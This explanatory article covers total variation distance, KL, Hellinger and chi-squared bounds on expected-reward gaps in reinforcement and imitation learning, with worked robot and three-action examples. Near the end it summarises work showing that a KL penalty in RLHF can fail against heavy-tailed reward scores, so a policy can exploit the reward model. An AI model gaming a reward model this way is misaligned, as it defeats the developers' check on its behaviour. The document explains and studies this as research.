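# Total variation bounds on performance gaps in reinforcement learning and imitation learning

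## What is total variation distance, and how does it limit a difference in expected reward?

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Probabilists use it to study how quickly a random process settles down, and statisticians use it to study how well data can tell two hypotheses apart. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) reviews ten such measures and gives examples in which the rate at which one distribution approaches another depends on the measure.

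Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, while imitation learning trains it to copy recorded behaviour. Researchers in both fields often use TV to limit how much the average reward can differ between two systems that behave almost alike, or between the setting where a system trained and the setting where it is later used. If the total reward always lies in a range of width R, the two averages differ by at most R times the TV distance between the two distributions of total reward.

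### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment determines where an episode begins and which state follows each action. An episode is one complete run, or "one play of the game" (Hamid, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* course notes), and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its return is its total reward. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected return, the average over all trajectories weighted by probability. The value gap is the difference between two policies' expected returns.

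A robot carries a parcel past two junctions, so the horizon is 2. At each junction it goes through a corridor or across an open yard, and each yard crossing has a 30% chance of rain soaking the parcel. The return is 1 if the parcel stays dry and 0 if it gets wet. One policy always takes the corridor and always earns 1. Another takes the corridor at the first junction but crosses the yard at the second with probability 0.1. Under this second policy, the parcel gets wet in 3% of episodes, so the expected return is 0.97 and the value gap is 0.03.

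If the second robot learned by watching the first, the first is the expert and the second is the learner. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner sees recorded trajectories but is judged by a reward function it never observes. The expert need not be optimal. The return lies between 0 and R, wherever in the episode the reward arrives. If each step can earn up to 1, R can be as large as the episode length H. If the only reward is a pass-or-fail mark of 0 or 1 at the end, R is 1 even when the episode has thousands of steps.

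A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every possible trajectory. The expert robot always follows the trajectory (corridor, corridor, dry). The learner follows that trajectory with probability 0.9, crosses the yard and stays dry with probability 0.07, and crosses the yard and gets wet with probability 0.03. We can therefore compare two policies, or one policy in two environments, by comparing the two distributions over trajectories.

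### Four definitions of the distance

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes. These four quantities are equal, and each can serve as the definition of TV(P, Q). For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums.

- The largest gap on an event: the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.
- Half the L1 distance: ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.
- One minus the overlap: 1 − Σ min(P(x), Q(x)).
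- The smallest probability of disagreement: the minimum of Pr(X ≠ Y) over all couplings of P and Q.

A coupling is a way of drawing X and Y jointly so that X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. The two draws can be dependent.

The first three definitions agree because P and Q each sum to 1, so P's total excess over Q on some outcomes equals Q's total excess over P on others. We call this total s. The gap in probability is largest for the set of outcomes where P(x) > Q(x), since adding any other outcome cannot widen the gap and removing one of these narrows it. The largest gap is therefore s. The L1 distance counts the excess on both sides, so it is 2s, and half of it is s. The overlap is P without its excess, so it equals 1 − s.

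The coupling definition also gives s. For any coupling and any event A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X lands in A while Y does not, which is at most Pr(X ≠ Y). So Pr(X ≠ Y) is at least s for every coupling, and the following coupling attains s. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − s. On heads, draw one outcome from the overlap, rescaled to sum to 1, and use it for both X and Y. On tails, draw X from the outcomes where P exceeds Q and Y from those where Q exceeds P, each in proportion to the excess. Then X follows P, Y follows Q, and they differ only on tails, which has probability s.

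An example with three actions and a single step shows all four. One policy chooses among the actions with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the other with Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The event "the policy takes the first action" has probability 0.5 under P and 0.4 under Q, and no event has a larger gap. The L1 distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2, and half of it is 0.1. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The best coupling gives both policies the same action 90% of the time, and in the other 10% it gives P the first action and Q the third. Drawing the two actions independently is also a coupling, but then they differ 65% of the time.

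### The bound on expected reward

Let f be a reward that depends on the outcome, with smallest value m and largest value m + R. Then

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ R × TV(P, Q).

The quickest proof draws X and Y from the best coupling. Since X follows P and Y follows Q, the average of f(X) − f(Y) is the gap in expected reward. The value of f(X) − f(Y) is zero when X and Y agree and at most R in either direction when they disagree, which happens with probability TV(P, Q). The gap is therefore at most R · TV(P, Q) in either direction.

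A second proof also shows when the bound is exact. Because P − Q sums to zero, subtracting the constant m from every reward leaves the gap unchanged:

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) (f(x) − m).

Each factor f(x) − m lies between 0 and R. Outcomes that are more likely under P therefore contribute at most R times their total excess probability, which is R × TV, and outcomes that are more likely under Q contribute nothing positive. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction. The bound is reached when f takes its highest value on every outcome that is more likely under P and its lowest value on every outcome that is more likely under Q. Outcomes that are equally likely under both can have any reward in the range.

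A reward of 1 on outcomes more likely under P than under Q, and 0 elsewhere, therefore always attains the bound. *On the Random Sampling of Pairs, with Pedestrian examples* (2012) gives this as an identity, in which TV is the largest difference in expectation over all functions with values between 0 and 1. The same function is the best test for telling P from Q after seeing one outcome. If the two distributions are equally likely to have produced that outcome, a guess is right with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% in the three-action case, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

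Three rewards on those three actions give quite different gaps:

| Reward for each action | Expected under P | Expected under Q | Gap | Range × TV | Maximum reward × TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.9, 0.8) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The reward (1, 0, 0) attains the bound. With (0, 1, 0), only the action that both policies take equally often earns a reward, so the gap is 0 while the bound is still 0.1. With (1, 0.9, 0.8), the range of rewards is only 0.2, and the range-based bound is again exact because the action that P takes more often than Q has the highest reward and the action that Q takes more often than P has the lowest. A bound that uses the maximum reward instead of the range gives 0.1, which is five times too large. This error can grow without limit. For example, adding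 100 to every reward leaves the gap and the range-based bound at 0.02 but raises the maximum-based bound to 10.1.

### The factor of two in published bounds

Published versions of this inequality often differ by a factor of two, sometimes because their conventions differ and sometimes because of a loose step in a proof.

Some authors define TV as the full L1 distance, without the half. The lecture notes *Coupling and total variational distance* define it equivalently, as twice the largest gap in probability on any event. On that scale the distance runs from 0 to 2, the three-action example has a distance of 0.2, and the correct bound is R/2 times the distance. Mixing the conventions can double the bound, which leaves it valid but looser than necessary, or halve it, which makes it false. The factor of two also matters for quantities measured in training. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region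 in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists the identity that the average of |1 − P(x)/Q(x)|, with x drawn from Q, equals 2 × TV. An average of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a TV of 0.1.

A loose bound usually comes from bounding the size of the reward instead of its range. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, defines total variation distance as the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities of the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The paper then proves that a distance of ε allows a gap in expected reward of at most 2ε for any reward between 0 and 1. The proof replaces each reward by 1 inside a sum of absolute values, which gives the L1 distance, at most 2ε. Subtracting ½ from every reward first would not change the gap, but each reward would then have absolute value at most ½, and the same step would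 give a bound of ε.

The extra factor raises the number of expert demonstrations needed in Ciosek's main result to guarantee that a learner's average reward per step falls within η of the expert's. That number is the larger of 800|S| and 450 log(2/δ), multiplied by τ³/η². Here |S| is the number of states, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the expert's starting state has little effect on where it is. Using the tighter constant in the same proof reduces 800 to 288 and 450 to 162, so the guarantee needs about a third of the data with the same algorithm and assumptions.

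A factor of two is correct when we know only that |f| ≤ C, because the reward may then run from −C to C, a range of 2C, and 2C × TV is the best possible bound. The proof in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shifts a reward from [−B, B] to [0, 2B] and then multiplies the distance by 2B. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training language models to write code over several turns, applies 2C × TV to a reward in [0, 1]. With C = 1, this gives 2 × TV for a single step, twice the bound obtained from the range. Textbooks avoid this extra factor by using the oscillation of f, its largest value minus its smallest, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes is at most 1 for a function with values in [0, 1].

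A simple example is usually enough to check the constant factor in a bound. If two distributions have no outcomes in common, and the reward is 1 on every outcome of the first and 0 on every outcome of the second, their expected rewards differ by 1. A bound for rewards in [0, 1] that gives 2 in this example is loose by a factor of two, and one that gives ½ is wrong.

### One number for every reward

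Computing TV requires no knowledge of the reward. If two trajectory distributions are within 0.1 of each other in TV, the expected value of any return with range 1 differs by at most 0.1 between them. This makes the bound useful in imitation learning, where the learner must do well on a reward it never observes, and in any case where people will later judge a system by standards they cannot state in advance.

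Ciosek also proves the converse, that if a learner's expected reward is within ε of the expert's for every reward function between 0 and 1, its TV from the expert is at most ε. For each event, the proof uses the reward that is 1 on that event and 0 elsewhere. Ciosek describes matching the expert in TV and matching it on every reward between 0 and 1 as the same goal up to a multiplicative constant, and with the tight version of the bound that constant is 1. So TV is the smallest bound that holds for all such rewards at once.

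The bound describes the reward that makes the gap largest, which may not be the reward of interest. In the robot example the trajectory distributions are 0.1 apart, so the bound allows a gap of 0.1, while the true gap in dry parcels is 0.03. The gap would equal the bound if the robot were rewarded for staying indoors, whether or not the parcels got wet. If the reward of each of the three actions were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average size of the gap would be 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033.

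TV also doesn't show which policy is better. The reward (0, 0, 1) makes Q better by 0.1 and the reward (1, 0, 0) makes P better by 0.1, but the distance is 0.1 in both cases. A learner at a given distance from its expert may therefore be worse, equally good or better. Knowing more about the reward often allows a tighter bound. One can consider a narrower class of rewards than all bounded functions, or compare only the features of a trajectory that affect the return, since processing outcomes never increases the distance. For the robots, the only such feature is whether the parcel stays dry. The probability of this differs by 0.03 between the two policies, and the bound then equals the true gap.

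## Why can processing the outcomes never increase the distance?

Checking whether a robot's parcel is dry processes a whole trajectory into one of two outcomes, and it reduces the distance between the two robots' distributions from 0.1 to 0.03. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that applying the same processing step to two distributions can never increase the distance between them.

Let P and Q be distributions over outcomes x, and let K be an operation that turns x into a new outcome y with probability K(y|x). K can be a fixed rule, such as "keep only the last state", or it can involve chance, as a noisy sensor does. Write KP for the distribution of y when x follows P, and KQ for its distribution when x follows Q. Then

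TV(KP, KQ) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The same inequality holds for every f-divergence. An f-divergence compares P with Q through the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Convexity means that the average of f over several numbers is never less than f of their average. Taking f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives TV, t ln t gives KL divergence, (√t − 1)² gives squared Hellinger distance and (t − 1)² gives chi-squared divergence.

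### A proof by coupling and a proof by convexity

For TV, we draw X and Y from a coupling of P and Q that minimizes the probability that they differ, which is then TV(P, Q). If X = Y, we apply K once and use the result for both. Otherwise, we apply K to each separately. The two results have distributions KP and KQ, and they can differ only when X and Y differ, so they differ with probability at most TV(P, Q). Since TV(KP, KQ) is the smallest probability of differing over all couplings of KP and KQ, it is also at most TV(P, Q).

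The inequality becomes an equality if we keep x alongside y, meaning that the two distributions of (x, y) are exactly as far apart as the two distributions of x. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), a paper on imitation learning, proves this with the same coupling. Any loss of distance therefore comes from discarding x.

Other f-divergences have no such coupling formula, so the general proof uses convexity. For each y, KP(y)/KQ(y) is the average of P(x)/Q(x), weighted by the probability of x given y under Q. By convexity, f of this average is at most the average of f(P(x)/Q(x)). Multiplying by KQ(y) and summing over y gives D_f(KP, KQ) ≤ D_f(P, Q). Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give the full proof, including the case where some outcomes are possible under P but not under Q, and credit it to a 1966 paper by Ali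 and Silvey.

The three-action example, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), shows the averaging. Suppose an observer cannot distinguish the second action from the third. Their ratios are 1 and 2/3, and the merged action has the average ratio, 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. TV stays at 0.1, but KL divergence falls from 0.030 to 0.020. If the observer instead cannot distinguish the first action from the third, the merged action has probability 0.7 under both policies, and TV and KL both fall to 0. Merging outcomes with different ratios always lowers KL, but it lowers TV only if some of those outcomes are likelier under P and others are likelier under Q.

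The bound on expected reward is a special case of the inequality. Given a reward between 0 and 1, we can flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward. The flip is a random operation on the outcome, and the overall probability of heads is the expected reward. The probabilities of heads under P and Q therefore differ by at most TV(P, Q). Gerchinovitz and colleagues use an equivalent construction to extend the result to all f-divergences. The KL version gives sharper bounds on rewards, which the next section covers.

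### From trajectory to state to reward

A trajectory includes everything that happens in an episode. The first t steps are a function of the trajectory, the state at step t is a function of those steps, and a reward that depends on that state is a function of the state. The distance between two policies can only stay the same or shrink each time we apply a function, so the trajectory TV is an upper limit on all the other distances. When neither of two quantities is a function of the other, such as the state at step 3 and the length of the episode, either distance can be the larger one, but the trajectory TV still limits both.

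*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) applies this limit to language models. The policy that writes the training responses often differs slightly from the policy being trained, for example because the two run on different software. The prompt and the first few tokens of a response are a function of the prompt and the whole response, so the distributions over partial responses are never further apart than the distributions over full ones. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the per-token TV is at most 0.005 and the TV over whole responses is 0.05. Adding up the per-token limits gives 0.05 after 10 tokens and 1, the largest possible TV, after 200. The data-processing limit stays at 0.05 for all 4,096 tokens.

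Picking one of a trajectory's H steps uniformly at random and keeping only its state and action is also a form of processing. The result is a sample from the policy's average state-action distribution. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that any f-divergence between two policies' average state-action distributions is at most the same divergence between their trajectory distributions. They train a learner to reduce the state-action divergence because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, which makes the trajectory divergence hard to estimate from samples.

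However, the trajectory divergence can be large even when the state-action divergence is small. Suppose an expert driver never sounds the horn, a learner sounds it at each step with probability 0.01, and the horn has no effect on the traffic. The state-action TV is 0.01, but over 100 steps the learner sounds the horn at least once in 63% of episodes, so the trajectory TV is 0.63. If the return is a sum of rewards for individual states and actions, its expected value depends only on the state-action distribution, so the state-action TV is enough to bound the performance gap. If the driver instead fails a test by sounding the horn even once, only the trajectory TV gives a valid bound.

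### Why the shared environment adds nothing

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It contains the probability of the first state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. When two policies act in the same environment, the first-state and next-state factors are the same for both, and they cancel in the ratio:

P(trajectory)/Q(trajectory) = the product over steps of π(action | state)/π′(action | state),

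where π is the policy that produces P and π′ the one that produces Q. An f-divergence depends on P only through this ratio, so all of the difference comes from the actions.

The coupling argument gives the same result one step at a time. If two histories match through the latest action, we can draw the same next state for both, so the environment adds no disagreement. In the robot example, the distance between the two policies' route choices is 0.1 before it rains. The weather only splits the learner's yard crossings into dry and wet ones, so the distance stays 0.1.

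The environment still affects the distance, because it determines which states come up and therefore how often the two policies can act differently. If the policies run in different environments, such as a simulator and the real world, the environments' factors no longer cancel.

### The operation must be the same for both policies

K(y|x) may depend on x in any way, but not on which policy produced x. An opponent who adapts to a player's earlier moves, a website that locks an account after three failed logins, and a grader who reads a whole conversation before scoring it all meet this condition, because each would respond in the same way to the same history from another policy. The reward of Li and colleagues also meets it, because it is a fixed function of the prompt and the response.

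A grader who knows which system wrote an answer may not process both systems' outcomes in the same way, because two identical answers can then receive different scores. The same problem arises if a company assigns a lenient grader to one policy and a strict grader to the other. Even if the two policies are identical, so that their trajectory TV is 0, their average scores can differ by as much as the full range of the reward.

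Retraining a grader on each new policy's outputs causes the same problem. Each round of Ke and colleagues' algorithm collects trajectories from the current learner, updates a model that distinguishes them from the expert's, and uses that model's output as the learner's reward. Because the reward changes each round, a learner's score can fall even if its behaviour has hardly changed. The TV bound applies when the same round's model scores both learners.

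We can still compare scores from two graders if we count the change of grader separately. Let g₁ score the trajectories from P and g₂ score those from Q. Then

E_P[g₁] − E_Q[g₂] = (E_P[g₁] − E_Q[g₁]) + E_Q[g₁ − g₂].

The first difference uses a single grader, so it is at most R × TV. The second is the average disagreement between the graders on the same trajectories, which we can measure by having both score a sample from Q. If R = 1, the trajectory TV is 0.02, and the graders' average scores on that sample differ by 0.1, the total gap is at most 0.12.

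Another option is to treat retraining itself as the operation. If the same training procedure turns any batch of trajectories into a grader, the grader is a function of the batch, and the premise holds again. But the relevant distance is now between whole batches. Two policies with a trajectory TV of 0.01 can produce batches of 1,000 independent trajectories with a TV of up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above 0.9999, so the bound is correct but useless.

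### Different behaviour can earn the same reward

Suppose one policy always answers an arithmetic question with "The answer is 12" and another always answers "That makes 12". They never produce the same response, so their trajectory TV is 1. A grader that checks only the number gives both full marks, so the TV between their reward distributions is 0. Two policies can therefore be close on one reward without being close in behaviour, but if they are close on every reward between 0 and 1, they are also close in behaviour.

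Ke and colleagues discuss a physical version of this example, in which an expert driver avoids an obstacle by steering left or right with equal probability. A learner that always steers left is at a trajectory TV distance of 0.5 from the expert but never crashes. They argue that in many tasks it is enough to copy one of the expert's ways of succeeding, and that trying to cover all of them can be worse, because a learner that can only represent one central steering angle plus random variation averages left and right and hits the obstacle.

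A noisy grader loses only part of the information. Suppose a grader passes correct answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.2. This is exactly equivalent to a grader that marks the answer correctly with probability 0.7, and otherwise ignores it and passes it with probability 2/3. Only the first case carries information about the answer, so the grader multiplies any difference in the rate of correct answers by 0.7. If two policies are right 80% and 50% of the time, their pass rates are 76% and 55%, a difference of 0.21 instead of 0.3.

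*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a general form of this result. The operation multiplies every f-divergence by at most one minus the smallest overlap between the output distributions of any two inputs. For the noisy grader, the overlap between the marks for correct and wrong answers is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the factor of 0.7.

### Measured differences prove a minimum distance

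The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance. Because success depends on the trajectory, a difference of 0.3 between two policies' success rates proves that their trajectory TV is at least 0.3. We don't need to know anything about the policies or the environment, only that the same test was applied to both. When the success rates are estimated, we must allow for sampling error. If one policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and the other in 50 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.17 to 0.43, so the data support a distance of at least 0.17.

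Any other measurement also gives a lower limit, and the largest limit is the most informative. For the two arithmetic policies, the success rate gives a lower limit of 0, but the first word of the response gives 1. Training a classifier to guess which policy produced a trajectory gives another lower limit. If each policy is equally likely to be the source and the classifier is right 80% of the time on new trajectories, the trajectory TV is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the TV is small, because a better classifier might still succeed.

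### Two experts who produce almost the same data

In imitation learning, the learner is an operation that turns a set of demonstrations into a policy, perhaps with some randomness, and it applies the same procedure whoever the expert was. If two experts would produce demonstrations with nearly the same distribution, the learned policies must also have nearly the same distribution, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

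Suppose two experts act identically except in one state, which an episode reaches with probability 1 in 1,000. In that state, one always turns left and the other always turns right. The learner sees 500 independent demonstrations from one of them. We can couple the two possible data sets by using the same chance events in both, so that they are identical unless some demonstration reaches that state. The probability that none does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606, so the TV between the two data sets is at most 0.394.

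If each expert is equally likely, the best possible guess is right with probability at most (1 + 0.394)/2, so any method is wrong at least 30% of the time. This limit is exact here. A learner that sees the special state in the data knows which expert it has, and otherwise it can only toss a coin, which gives an error rate of 0.606/2 = 0.303. More demonstrations help slowly:

| Demonstrations | TV between the two data sets | Lowest possible error rate |
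|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 45% |
| 500 | 0.394 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 18% |
| 2,302 | 0.900 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0.3% |

The loss from a wrong guess depends on the reward. Suppose the return is 0 if the learner turns the wrong way in the special state and 1 otherwise. A wrong guess then lowers the return from 1 to 0 in 1 of every 1,000 episodes on average. With 500 demonstrations, the expected loss, averaged over the two experts, is at least 0.303 × 0.001, or about 0.0003. If instead the episode stays in that state and every later step gives a reward only for the right action, the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

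Foster and colleagues use this second version to prove a lower bound on the error of any imitation learner. With n demonstrations, their rare state has probability 1/(56n), and an episode that starts there stays there. The two experts' answers differ only in those episodes, so the bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert for the right action at every step. Their proof limits the TV between the data sets to ½ through squared Hellinger distance, which introduces a large constant. The coupling argument limits the TV to n times the probability of the rare state, so that probability can be as high as 1/(2n) while the TV stays at most ½, which makes the guaranteed loss 28 times larger.

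Only different data can overcome this limit. If the person collecting demonstrations can start an episode in the special state, one demonstration from there is enough to tell the two experts apart.

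## What do KL, Hellinger and chi-squared bounds add?

Let Q be the distribution of outcomes under a baseline, such as the policy before an update, and P the distribution under a new policy. Moving 1% of probability onto an outcome raises TV by up to 0.01, whether the baseline produces that outcome in half of all episodes or in one in a million. KL divergence, squared Hellinger distance, chi-squared divergence and the maximum density ratio all depend on the ratio P/Q, so they rise more in the second case. A limit on one of them can therefore bound the probability of a success or an accident that is rare under the baseline much more tightly than a limit on TV can, and some of them also give bounds when rewards have no upper limit.

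### Definitions and conversions

The table gives each measure's value for the three-action example, where P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the TV is 0.1. Logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | Possible values | Value in the example | Limit it puts on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 0 to ∞ | 0.030 | 0.123 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, Hel² | Σ (√P − √Q)² | 0 to 2 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
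| Chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q) | Σ (P − Q)²/Q | 0 to ∞ | 0.058 | 0.121 |
| Maximum density ratio, M | largest P/Q | 1 to ∞ | 1.25 | 0.2 |

KL is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes from P, and chi-squared is the variance of P/Q over outcomes from Q. Both are infinite if the new policy does something the baseline never does, and neither is symmetric in P and Q. M is not an f-divergence, but it also obeys the data-processing inequality. Merging outcomes averages their ratios, and an average can't exceed the largest value.

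The four measures always come in the same order:

Hel² ≤ KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln M.

The last two steps hold because 1 + χ² is the average of P/Q under P. That average is at most M, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A bound on M therefore bounds the other three, but a bound on KL does not bound chi-squared or M.

Squared Hellinger distance is the only one of the four that limits TV from both sides:

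Hel²/2 ≤ TV ≤ Hel × √(1 − Hel²/4).

The left inequality holds because (√P − √Q)² is at most |P − Q|. The right inequality follows from writing |P − Q| as |√P − √Q| × (√P + √Q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products to the square root of the product of the sums of squares. By the left inequality, two distributions with a TV of 0.01 have a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.02, while their KL divergence can be infinite.

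The chi-squared divergence gives TV ≤ ½√χ². If the density ratio is at most M, then P and Q overlap by at least 1/M, so TV ≤ 1 − 1/M. Multiplying any of these bounds by the range R gives a bound on the value gap.

### Two ways to turn KL into a bound on TV

Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

To prove Pinsker's inequality, let A be the set of outcomes that P makes more likely, and let p and q be its probabilities under P and Q, so that p − q = TV. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the two-outcome distributions is at most the full KL. It is called the binary KL:

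kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

As q moves away from p, kl(p, q) grows at the rate |p − q|/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the rate is at least 4|p − q|, and integrating it from p to q gives kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV² ≤ 1 − e^(−KL), follows from the Hellinger bound on TV, which can be written as TV² ≤ 1 − (1 − Hel²/2)². KL is at least −2 ln(1 − Hel²/2), so (1 − Hel²/2)² is at least e^(−KL). Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive sharper versions of both inequalities by reducing them to the two-outcome case, a reduction they credit Harremoës and Vajda with observing in great generality in 2011.

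| KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.9998 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter upper bound on total variation (TV) up to a KL of 1.594, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018), and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the tighter one beyond that. At a KL of 8, Pinsker's bound is 2, which is vacuous because TV never exceeds 1. Bretagnolle–Huber still guarantees that the two distributions overlap by at least 0.00017. That overlap is too small to give a useful bound on reward, but it rules out any test that can tell the distributions apart with certainty.

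### Applying KL directly to a rare success

Suppose a policy succeeds at 1% of its tasks, and a new policy has a trajectory KL of 0.02 from it. Pinsker's inequality limits the TV distance to 0.10, which allows a new success rate of up to 11%. Because success is an event, the data-processing inequality also gives kl(p, 0.01) ≤ 0.02 for the new success rate p. Solving this numerically shows that p is at most 3.6%.

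The KL alone cannot give a tighter limit. A policy that makes every successful trajectory 3.56 times as likely and every other trajectory 0.974 times as likely has a trajectory KL of 0.02 and succeeds 3.6% of the time.

Pinsker's inequality is so loose here because its proof replaces 1/(q(1 − q)) with its smallest value, 4, while the true value at q = 0.01 is about 101. At a baseline success rate of 50%, the two methods almost agree, with Pinsker's inequality giving 60% and numerical inversion of the binary KL giving 59.97%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the binary KL has no algebraic inverse, but that inverting it numerically always gives a bound at least as tight as those from its simplified versions.

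The coin-flip argument used for TV extends this calculation to any return between 0 and 1. A baseline average of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.036. But a policy that never succeeds can have a trajectory KL of only 0.010 from the baseline, so a KL of 0.02 does not guarantee that the agent keeps its skill.

### Chi-squared and the variance of the reward

Chi-squared gives a bound that depends on how much the reward varies under the baseline, instead of its full range:

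|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ √(χ²(P‖Q) × Var_Q(f)).

The gap equals the average under Q of (P/Q − 1) × (f − E_Q[f]), so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under Q, the mean square of the first factor is the chi-squared divergence, and the mean square of the second is the variance of the reward.

If a delivery robot's return ranges from 0 to 100 but has a standard deviation of only 2 under the baseline, a chi-squared of 0.04 limits the performance gap to √0.04 × 2 = 0.4. Converting chi-squared to TV first limits TV to 0.1 and the gap to 0.1 × 100 = 10. For the agent that succeeds at 1% of its tasks, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99, so a chi-squared of 0.02 limits the new success rate to 2.4%.

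The bound is exact when P/Q − 1 is proportional to the reward minus its average. In the three-action example with rewards (1, 0.9, 0.8), the bound is 0.0201 and the true gap is 0.02.

### Rare harms

If the baseline causes a serious accident in one of every million episodes, a TV of 0.01 allows the new policy to cause one in 1% of episodes, which is 10,000 times as often. The maximum density ratio gives a multiplicative bound instead:

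P(event) ≤ M × Q(event).

With M = 10, the accident rate is at most one in 100,000. The same inequality holds for the expected value of any nonnegative cost, even an unbounded one. The table shows the highest accident rate that each measure allows.

| What we know | Highest possible accident rate |
|---|---|
| TV ≤ 0.01 | 1% |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ 0.02, through Pinsker | 10% |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ 0.02, applied to the accident itself | 0.29% |
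| KL(Q‖P) ≤ 0.02, applied to the accident itself | 2.0% |
| Hel² ≤ 0.02 | 2.0% |
| χ²(P‖Q) ≤ 0.02 | 0.014% |
| M ≤ 10 | 0.001% |

The direction of KL matters when the new policy makes common an accident that the baseline almost never has. KL(P‖Q) averages over what the new policy does, so it gives the accident much more weight than KL(Q‖P), which averages over what the baseline does.

Some simple ways of choosing actions limit M by design. For example, if a language model writes n responses and a scoring model picks the best, the chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the n is. The probability of harm is therefore at most n times that of a single response, however the scoring model ranks the responses.

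Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2016, use the same principle. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by estimated value, keeps a top fraction of the baseline's probability, such as the best tenth, and samples from the remaining actions in proportion to their baseline probabilities. Keeping the best tenth limits the density ratio to at most 10, and no other policy within that limit has a higher estimated value. The guarantee depends on the baseline, so if the baseline causes harm 5% of the time, the quantilizer could cause it 50% of the time.

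A learner that only sees an expert's actions can't calculate M, because it doesn't know the expert's probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a bound on rare events for such a learner in an environment that never restarts. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert and updates how plausible each one is. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models assigns to it. When those models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the expert to act. These requests become rarer over time.

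The main theorem shows that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the learner acts. It assumes that the true demonstrator is among the learner's candidate models and that the environment responds in the same way to both. In a simulation with about half a million possible models of a travel agent, the learner asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

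The theorem's numerical guarantee is extremely weak because the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has an initial weight of 0.1, and α, which controls how many models the learner considers, is 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator causes with probability less than about 10^(−345,000). The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the true model drops out of the set of models the learner considers, which can happen with probability up to α divided by the initial weight, or 1% here. It proves that a learner can keep the demonstrator's rare events rare without knowing the environment, but it can't be used to certify a one-in-a-million accident rate.

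### Rewards with no upper limit

The TV bound is infinite when R is infinite, and limiting KL may not help either. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the language model close to its starting point, where they expect the reward model to be accurate.

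*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. For any such distribution with a finite average, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL.

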